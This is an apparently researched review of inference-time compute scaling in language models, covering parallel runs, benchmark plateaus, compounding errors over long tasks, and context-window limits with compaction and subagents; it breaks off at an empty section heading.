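Splitting the token budget across parallel runs helped only once each run had enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform a single run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE. On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only near the cap, between 5 million and 30 million tokens. Parallel runs also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A model that usually succeeds on its first run has little to gain from nine more, and splitting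 the budget limits how far each run can get.

The HealthBench figure for ten runs is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers. On a sample where two stronger models gave similar scores, its score was off by more than 0.2, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, in about 35% of cases. The team argues that these errors cancel out because they went in both directions about equally often. That is true of an average, but picking the best of ten attempts favours the ones that the grader overrated. The gain on HLE is more trustworthy, because GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers there.

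McFadyen and colleagues describe all their results as a conservative lower bound. They used one general scaffold and three simple methods, with no search over partial solutions and no tuning for particular benchmarks. A better scaffold could raise the scores or move the plateaus, perhaps more on some benchmarks than on others.

### Saturation in open models

In smaller, openly available models, the point where accuracy levels off also depends on the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora et al., 2025) tested 19 of them on five benchmarks and estimated the number of arithmetic operations used for each answer. On GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), accuracy levelled off below about 10¹⁶ operations per question. On AIME questions and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), it levelled off at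 much higher compute.

The paper attributes the flattening to basic limitations in the models that extra reasoning cannot overcome. Its design cannot establish that, because each model answered each question only once, and the test did not control how long the model reasoned. The curves connect results from different models, so a flat stretch may mean only that the models that wrote the most were not the best ones.

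One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, allows a comparison at several levels of compute because it has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. At those settings it scored 43%, 57% and 80% on the 2025 AIME, and 55%, 69% and 71% on GPQA. On two easier benchmarks, where it had almost no room left to improve, it did no better at high effort than at medium, scoring about 95% on MATH-500 and 93% on GSM8K.

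Nearly all of the models in that comparison used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Harder questions could produce this pattern even if longer reasoning did no harm.

Whether a curve flattens also depends on how a system picks its answer. In August 2026, Hariri and colleagues released 1,403,520 sampled responses, including 80 from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 competition problems. Median coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response, rose from 56.5% with one response to 82.1% with 80, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. For the best model with a single response, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, coverage rose from 75.6% to 91.7%, but choosing the most common answer scored only 78.3%. A chart of that model's voted answers would therefore look nearly flat, even though its coverage rose by 16 points.

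More attempts can also make up for shorter reasoning. With 80 attempts on another set of 186 competition problems, gpt-oss-20b reached 72.6% coverage at low effort, 91.9% at medium and 93.6% at high. Medium and high effort were almost level, partly because few unsolved problems remained. When another model picked one answer without seeing the solution, the scores were 58.1% at low effort, 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high.

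### What $300 buys on an unsolved problem

Tests made of unsolved problems leave far more room for scores to rise. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. The AI model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a program then checks the proof.

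Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra had solved 2 problems for roughly $20,000 in the benchmark run. Across all its attempts, it solved 5 for over $220,000, raising the average cost per solved problem from about $10,000 to about $44,000.

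Astra solved one of the three additional problems twice, for $405 and $1,384, and the other two once each, for $363 and $617. All four successful attempts would have hit the $300 limit, so the larger budget helped. Repeated attempts also helped, because Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts each. Most of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 on the remaining 63 problems, none of which Astra solved.

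Despite those failures, Astra might still solve some of the 63 problems at similar budgets. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, three attempts would all fail 30% of the time. But 172 failures in a row suggest that few of the remaining problems are that easy for it. The results do not form a scaling curve, because the budget, the set-up and the number of attempts all varied. Epoch AI leaves for future work a systematic test of how the number of solved problems grows with budget and attempts.

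Requiring a formal proof adds to the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The model may also have to prove standard results that are missing from Lean's mathematical library. An OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A $300 limit that is enough for an ordinary proof may therefore be far too small for a formal one.

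*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many of them came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. AI systems can evidently solve more than five of the problems, but the total of 17 combines different systems and budgets and includes any solutions by people, so it doesn't measure how much extra inference contributed.

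### Plateaus that the test creates

Some curves flatten because the test keeps the model from using its full token budget, for example by capping the number of turns. Evaluators usually allow 50 to 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate as about 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Token use grows faster than the number of turns because the model re-reads a longer record at every turn. If an evaluator raises the token budget from 1 million to 30 million but keeps the 50-turn cap, a typical run still ends at around half a million tokens, so the curve is flat over that range even if more turns would have improved the model's results.

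Time limits have a similar effect. On Terminal-Bench they range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. A slower model can generate fewer tokens within the same limit, and a slow command uses up time without using tokens.

Poor handling of the context window can also end a run early. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record with each call, rereads the whole record every time, and has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The window fills up after 100 calls, when the agent has read about 10 million tokens. Without compaction it has to stop, so its curve is flat beyond 10 million tokens even if it was close to a solution.

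Some of the flattening between medium and high effort could also come from the cap on response length. In Hariri and colleagues' data, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's high-effort responses to the 186 competition problems reached the cap of 81,920 tokens, compared with none at low effort. A response that reaches the cap may end before it gives an answer.

Faulty test items and graders lower the highest score a model can reach. On HLE, GPT-4o-mini rejected 22 of 184 answers that two stronger models both judged correct, and nearly all the disagreements came from 3 of the 20 questions in the sample. On such a question, a model may submit a right answer repeatedly and never get credit. The scaffold's feedback makes this worse by marking the right answer as wrong.

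Performance can also flatten because of how a method divides its tokens among attempts. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) tested a method that spends more of its token budget trying different openings to a solution. Across four sets of mathematics problems, one baseline improved only slowly between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, while the new method largely avoided that slowdown with the same budgets.

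Readers often cannot check for these effects because publications leave out the limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources reporting results on their benchmarks, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cap on turns. Even published budgets can be hard to compare. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets a limit of 1 million output tokens per attempt for its separate collection of open problems, but an agent could use many times that number of total tokens.

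## Do errors build up over long reasoning?

A model that works for longer has more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is the best-known proponent of the view that this limits language models. He argues that if a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model never repairs an error, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n.

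### The formula and the repair rate

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of task the model can finish at a given success rate.

The formula assumes that every error is permanent. If the model instead catches and fixes a share r of its errors, each step leaves a lasting error with probability e(1 − r), and the task succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − r))^n. The table keeps e at 0.1% and varies only the repair rate r.

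| Share of errors repaired | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The dispute is about how high the repair rate is, and whether it stays high as tasks get longer.

The argument also depends on what counts as a step, and its original form counts every token. But a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer 80% of the time makes only about 4.5 lasting errors per million tokens. Either the model rarely makes mistakes on tokens that matter, or it corrects most of them.

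Models seem to have more trouble finding an error than fixing it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models that failed to locate a reasoning error could often correct it once they were told where it was. The notes describe a proof checker, OSVerify, that builds on this. One agent goes through a solution piece by piece and lists possible errors, and another judges whether each is real and serious.

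Checking can also introduce errors, because prompting models to reconsider their answers can lead them to replace correct ones with wrong ones (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). Even a low rate of such mistakes matters over a long task. If checking repairs 99% of errors, a 10,000-step task succeeds 90% of the time, but if it also spoils one correct step in 10,000, success falls to about 33%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the plan. In models that answered without reasoning, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. Alibaba's Qwen3, with reasoning switched on, was still fairly accurate at turn 100. That is encouraging for reasoning models, although 100 turns is short compared with agent runs that now last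 for days.

On real research problems, much of the repair may come from outside the model. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), one mathematician's account of working with an AI system, reports that without outside checks, a wrong intermediate result spread unnoticed into later work and led to a contradiction far from its cause. The worst setbacks happened when somebody put off a check. The mathematician contributed mainly by asking what known result each claim agreed with and what the output would look like if it were wrong. The project's success is therefore evidence about the repair rate of a person and a model together, which could be much higher than the model's own.

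### Exponential decay on artificial tasks

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) found that success does fall roughly exponentially on problems made of many small operations. They tested five models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All five are distilled models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model, R1. The four tasks were adding a list of whole numbers, checking whether brackets nest properly, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Problems ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random problems at each size.

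The team fitted a curve in which the success rate's margin above a floor shrinks in proportion to exp(−n/ν), where n is the number of items. The decay scale ν is the number of items at which this margin has shrunk to 37% of its starting value. On addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, so each extra number reduced the remaining margin by about 3.7% for the smallest model and about 0.3% for the largest.

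On the addition task, the decay scale ν grew as the 0.69 power of the number of parameters (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size multiplied ν by about 1.6. At that rate, handling lists ten times longer would take about 28 times as many parameters. The estimated exponents for the other tasks were also between 0 and 1, so larger models kept improving, but with diminishing returns.

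These results fit the compounding formula, but they don't establish that errors building up caused the decline. The study varied problem size, not inference compute, so it cannot show what happens when a model spends longer on the same problem. Laber and colleagues also assumed an exponential shape, comparing one exponential curve with the same floor for every model and another with a separate floor for each. They stopped responses at 75,000 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong. On long bracket problems, the smaller models often gave no answer, which is a different failure from making a mistake partway through.

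The models are small by current standards, and DeepSeek built the 70-billion-parameter one on a different base model from the other four, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. The tasks are also artificial, since an agent that can run a short program would add 500 numbers correctly every time. The study is best read as measuring how reliably a small model carries out a long routine procedure in its own text.

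### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR has tested many AI models on more realistic tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and recorded how long skilled people need for each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple statistical model explained METR's early results reasonably well. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, during each minute that a person would need for the task.

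Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes. On Ord's model, this means a failure rate of about 1.2% for each minute a person would need. The 59 minutes work like a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, for example from 50% to 25%.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also noted that the data mixed people of different ability, which alone could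 produce the slower decline.

The fit to the AI results was loose. A constant rate implies that the time horizon at 80% success is about a third of the horizon at 50%, but METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. METR also read samples of failed runs and saw that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

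Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the failure rate changes over a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows what those values imply for models or people with the same 50% horizon.

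| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/70 | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling failure rate makes success on very long tasks more likely than the compounding formula predicts, but makes high reliability on short tasks harder to reach. It would also be consistent with an agent that makes most of its fatal mistakes early, for instance by misunderstanding the task. Estimates at the extremes are shaky. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does, yet their horizons at 99% success differ by a factor of 20, and Ord concluded that such horizons are deeply uncertain.

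The failure rate may only appear to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1% per minute, and half are hard, with a rate of 5%. At one hour, the agent succeeds on 94% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, or 49% overall. At two hours, it still succeeds on 44% overall, whereas a single constant rate would give 24%. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can produce any Weibull curve with k below 1, and METR's type of curve if it is shallow enough. Such a curve, however precisely measured, cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task.

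Running the same task repeatedly gives more information, because two runs tend to succeed or fail together when tasks differ widely in difficulty. In Zhao's model, two runs both succeed half the time at a task length shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1/k). If the ordinary horizon is 60 minutes and the failure rate is constant, that length should be 30 minutes. If it is 40 minutes instead, k is about 1.7 and the failure rate is rising.

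Zhao applied this test to two overlapping releases of METR's results, one with 170 tasks and one with 228. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five of the strongest models in the earlier release, the estimates pointed to a rising rate, as compounding errors would produce. The later results were less consistent. The rate appeared to rise for three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful comparison, which used only runs started at different times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of ten strong models showed a clear rise.

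This reading of repeated runs depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If difficulty grows faster than human time, k rises above 1 even if errors don't build up. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the opening parts of a task as well as the whole, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agents recover. No one has yet done this on realistic work, and METR's data fit falling, constant and rising failure rates about equally well.

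The failure rate per human-minute also depends on how much compute the model gets. On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI measured horizons seven times as long when the same models had larger token budgets. If the failure rate is constant within a task, the models failed one-seventh as often per human-minute with the larger budgets. Some of the improvement probably came from runs that needed more tokens to finish, but extra steps clearly did not do more harm than good on those tasks.

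### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On some problems, more reasoning makes answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find such cases and tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked for more or less reasoning through a token budget in the prompt or a built-in effort setting. In the second, they collected five responses to each question without setting a length, then ranked them by length.

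In the simplest task, models had to count two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also contained irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning and 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 chose its own reasoning length and the question contained five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest responses to 30% on the longest. In their written reasoning, models often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

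Models made different kinds of errors on other tasks. When predicting students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer and relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few worked examples largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, models that chose how long to reason did worse in their longest responses, where they tended to test too many hypotheses and doubt sound deductions.

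The effect was far from universal. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on a version of the counting task with code snippets as distractions, at least when the researchers controlled the reasoning length. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning got longer.

Ranking a model's own responses by length leaves cause and effect unclear, since a model may reason longer because it is already confused. The set-up that asked for a fixed amount of reasoning gives better evidence. Accuracy often declined less there, though Claude Opus 4 still got worse on both counting tasks. The tasks were deliberately chosen as traps, and the models are now more than a year old. The experiment does show that a model can reason itself out of a correct answer, so extra steps sometimes introduce systematic errors that repeating the same kind of reasoning won't remove. McFadyen and colleagues'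 scaling curves could not have detected such reversals, because a correct answer counts even if the model later abandons it.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) later reported a similar limit, finding that longer reasoning does not reliably help on questions that depend mainly on knowing facts. This makes sense because a model cannot deduce a date or name it never learned, although its reasoning can lead it to accept a plausible guess. The paper also cites research in which accuracy first rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, partly because errors accumulated.

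Training can change where the decline begins. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model's accuracy collapsed when it had to reason for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, reached at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Such short reasoning is weak evidence about long agent runs, but the result suggests that some inverse scaling comes from flaws in training.

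### A million steps without an error

The most direct reply to the argument that errors compound is a system that uses extra compute to correct errors at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and almost never with more.

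The new system, MAKER, split the task so that each call to the model made one move. The prompt contained only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. For each move, MAKER sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other, then passed the resulting position to the next call.

If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The chance that all s moves are correct is this probability raised to the power s. The lead k needed for a given overall success rate grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s, only slightly faster than the number of moves. The next table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle with a target of 95% overall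 success.

| Chance that one vote is wrong | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or more | no lead is enough | – |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a single unchecked pass through the puzzle would have essentially no chance of success, but requiring a three-vote lead for each move makes success very likely. A puzzle 1,000 times longer would need a lead of four. The votes for one move can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

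MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake, using a voting lead of three. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because GPT-4.1-mini's error rate jumped to around 10% once an answer exceeded about 700 tokens. Discarding these answers mattered mostly for moves that the model tended to get wrong repeatedly. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The low cost depends on splitting the work this finely. Votes count together only if they match exactly, and two long sequences of moves rarely match unless both are entirely correct. At an error rate of 1%, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would raise the expected cost more than 10,000-fold.

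The experiment shows that, under favorable conditions, compounding errors are not an obstacle in principle. The researchers supplied the plan and divided the task into steps. Each position contained everything the next call needed, so the system avoided the losses that come with compaction. Correct answers were identical strings of text that a program could count. The model's errors were also nearly independent. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both.

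Voting stops working when errors are not independent. *LEAD* (2026) compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. On the Towers of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% per step with up to 12 disks. On large Checkers Jumping puzzles, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 each got a few hard steps wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same mistake. On those steps, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The hard steps often differed between models, so a system that combines several models might get them right.

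A good checker can raise accuracy even when voting can't. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a check as multiplying the odds that an answer is right. Suppose a step is right 40% of the time, which is too low for voting to help if the wrong answers agree. If a checker passes right answers ten times as often as wrong ones, the odds rise from 2:3 to 20:3, so 87% of the answers it passes are right. A second, equally good and independent check raises that to 98.5%. Checks that miss the same errors add much less.

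Meyerson and colleagues have run preliminary experiments in which agents must plan the work themselves. To multiply large numbers, some agents proposed ways to divide the problem and others voted on the proposals. Multiplication has a known method and a single right answer, but an open-ended research project has no agreed list of steps. Two sensible choices of what to try next may have nothing in common, so there may be no matching votes to count.

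## What happens when the context window is full?

MAKER could make more than a million moves because each call needed only the current position of the disks. Most long tasks depend on more of their history, such as which files an agent has changed and which ideas failed and why. That history has to fit in the context window, but an agent that works for days reads and writes far more text than any window holds.

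### Why the window is finite

A language model generates each token by weighing it against the tokens before it, an operation that researchers call attention. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, the chips store a set of numbers for every token the model has read, known as the key-value (KV) cache. The formula in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the size of this cache:

memory = numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens in the context × simultaneous requests

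Epoch AI uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At one byte per number, a request of 8,000 tokens takes 280 megabytes, or about 35,000 bytes per token. At that rate, the model's full window of 256,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes.

The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, but all requests share one copy, while each request needs its own cache. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. After loading the parameters, it has room for the caches of about 46,000 requests of 8,000 tokens each, but only about 1,400 with full windows. The chips also have to reread a request's whole cache for every token they generate, so generation slows as the context grows.

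Attention also takes more computation in a longer context. The work for one new token is proportional to the number of tokens before it, so the work for a whole sequence grows with the square of its length. A text 16 times longer needs 256 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that raising the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 1,000 tokens of output, cuts the output of the same chips by a factor of 40. This estimate treats every request as new. An agent's next call mostly repeats the text of the last one, so a provider that has kept the cache can skip much of the work.

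### Larger windows

DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that inference-time scaling is limited by ordinary attention, whose computation grows quadratically with context length. Its V4 models alternate two kinds of layer that need less computation and memory. One kind merges the stored data for every 4 tokens into a single entry, and each new token uses only the most relevant entries (up to 1,024 in the larger model). The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

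Another design, Kimi Delta Attention, compresses the whole history into a state of fixed size, so its memory doesn't grow, but older information can fade. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses it in three of every four layers and keeps full attention in the fourth, where the cache still grows.

A window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, is now common among leading models. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at up to that length, and DeepSeek's V4 models match it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, reports the same length for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. To offer a window this long, developers need enough memory and must also train the model on long texts. DeepSeek began V4's training with sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million.

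### Quality falls before the window is full

Models tend to do worse as their context grows, even when there is plenty of room left. Researchers call this "context rot". *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents at lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, lost 28.3 points, partly because it more often made up answers about things the documents didn't mention. One model lost nothing, so a decline at this length is not inevitable.

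Results at a million tokens vary just as much. DeepSeek ran Claude Opus 4.6, its own V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MRCR, a test of retrieving particular passages from the context, and they scored 92.9, 83.5 and 76.3 out of 100. On CorpusQA, a question-answering test of the same length, they scored 71.7, 62.0 and 53.8. Extra inference compute made up for some of the difficulty, raising V4-Pro's MRCR score from 44.7 without reasoning to 83.3 at high effort, but maximum effort raised it only to 83.5.

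Agents build up their context gradually, and much of it consists of their own failed attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) tested four open models, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, on questions that take many searches to answer. In 58% of its runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 either gave up or gave a wrong answer that its own reasoning described as uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did so in 53%. Failed runs often ended in one of these two ways even on questions that the same model usually got right. Neither model ever ran out of context or turns on this benchmark.

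Xia and colleagues found that longer GLM-4.7 runs gave up more often than shorter runs with similar shares of fruitless steps, so the link between length and failure does not seem to arise only because hard questions make runs longer. Telling the model to keep searching barely changed how often it gave up or answered uncertainly, from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the accumulated text cut that rate to as little as 0.2%, which suggests that the text itself is much of the problem.

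### Compaction

Compaction begins when the record passes a set length. The scaffold asks the model to summarise whatever the rest of the task will need, then starts a new context with the original instructions, the summary and sometimes the latest messages. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems do this well before the window is full to avoid context rot. McFadyen and colleagues used a threshold of 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models.

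A long task needs repeated compaction. *RECAP* (2026) describes how each later compaction summarises the previous summary along with the newer work. A detail missing from one summary therefore cannot reappear in the next unless the agent finds it again.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from a single compaction. They collected 200 tasks in web search, software and office work that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped one run of each task 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through and had one of 12 models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from that point with only the summary, and was allowed no more actions than the original run had needed to finish.

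On average, 56.7% of the continued runs succeeded. The success rate was 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, and 46.0% with summaries by the worst. The agent and the tasks were the same for every summariser, so the gap reflects the quality of the summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) also found a large difference in task success after changing only the model that wrote the summary.

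These figures probably overstate the loss in ordinary use. Cutting a history to a tenth of its length is severe, and most of the histories would have fit easily in a modern window, since a whole software run averaged 8,800 tokens. Selecting tasks that the agent had solved three times in a row also exaggerates the fall from 100%, because an agent that solves a task only 80% of the time has a 51% chance of doing that. The strict limit on actions also left no room to recover from a poor summary.

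### Notes and files

An agent can also keep information outside its context, in files it can reopen later. Agents doing software work do this routinely, because the code they write stays on disk. Chen and colleagues used this to distinguish what the files preserve from what the summary preserves. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded. Where the agent had a summary, the share is averaged over the 12 summarising models.

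| Point at which the history was cut | Web search, with summary | Software, with summary and files | Software, files only | Software, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Late in a software task, an agent with no memory of its earlier work still succeeded 72% of the time, because it could read the partly finished code. A summary of the earlier work raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, probably because it included things the code does not show, such as earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and the next step. Each software figure comes from only about 32 tasks, so small differences, such as the one in the top row, mean little. In web search, the evidence existed only in the record of the agent's work, and the more of that record the agent lost, the less often it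 succeeded.

Files only partly solve the problem. The office tasks also left files behind, but only 32% of those runs succeeded on average. There were only 25 of these tasks, and their histories were much longer, averaging about 123,000 tokens for a full run. The experiment covers files that the work itself produced, whereas an agent that writes notes for later use has to decide in advance what will matter, as it does when writing a summary.

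### Subagents with fresh windows

An agent can also keep much of the record from building up, rather than compressing it afterwards, by handing subtasks to other agents. Each subagent works in an empty window and returns only a short result. The main agent never sees the subagent's failed attempts, but it also cannot check how the subagent reached its answer. Subagents can save time by working in parallel, but they save space in the main agent's window even when they work one after another.

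Xia and colleagues compared this method with several ways of shortening the record. The table shows results on BrowseComp with a limit of 100 turns per run.

| Method | Qwen3.5 correct | GLM-4.7 correct | Qwen3.5 tool calls per question | Qwen3.5 gave up or was wrong and unsure | Qwen3.5 gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35.0% | 33.8% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 49.0% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
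| Old tool results discarded at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 46.0% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Only recent tool results kept, plus summaries | 48.2% | 44.6% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Subagents | 54.0% | 44.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

Every remedy raised accuracy on BrowseComp by at least 8 points. Each also used far more tool calls, because the models kept searching instead of stopping, so Xia and colleagues regard these remedies as a form of inference-time scaling. Many runs in which the model would have given up ended without an answer instead, mostly because they ran out of turns. A higher turn limit might let some of them succeed.

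Subagents worked best for Qwen3.5, the model that did better without any remedy. For GLM-4.7, they had the lowest average accuracy of the seven remedies across the study's three benchmarks, at 57.5%, but that was still above the 51.8% without a remedy. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the skill the main agent needs to decide what to delegate and when. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study compared only a few models.

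The simplest way to get a fresh context window is to start the whole question again. Xia and colleagues ran each model eight times without any remedy, discarded the runs that ended with the model giving up or uncertain, and took the most common remaining answer. Qwen3.5 scored 62.3% on BrowseComp with this method. For the same number of tool calls, however, the best remedy did better than repeated attempts on the two benchmarks where models gave up most often, but repeated attempts did as well or better on the third.

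### Models that search their own stored text

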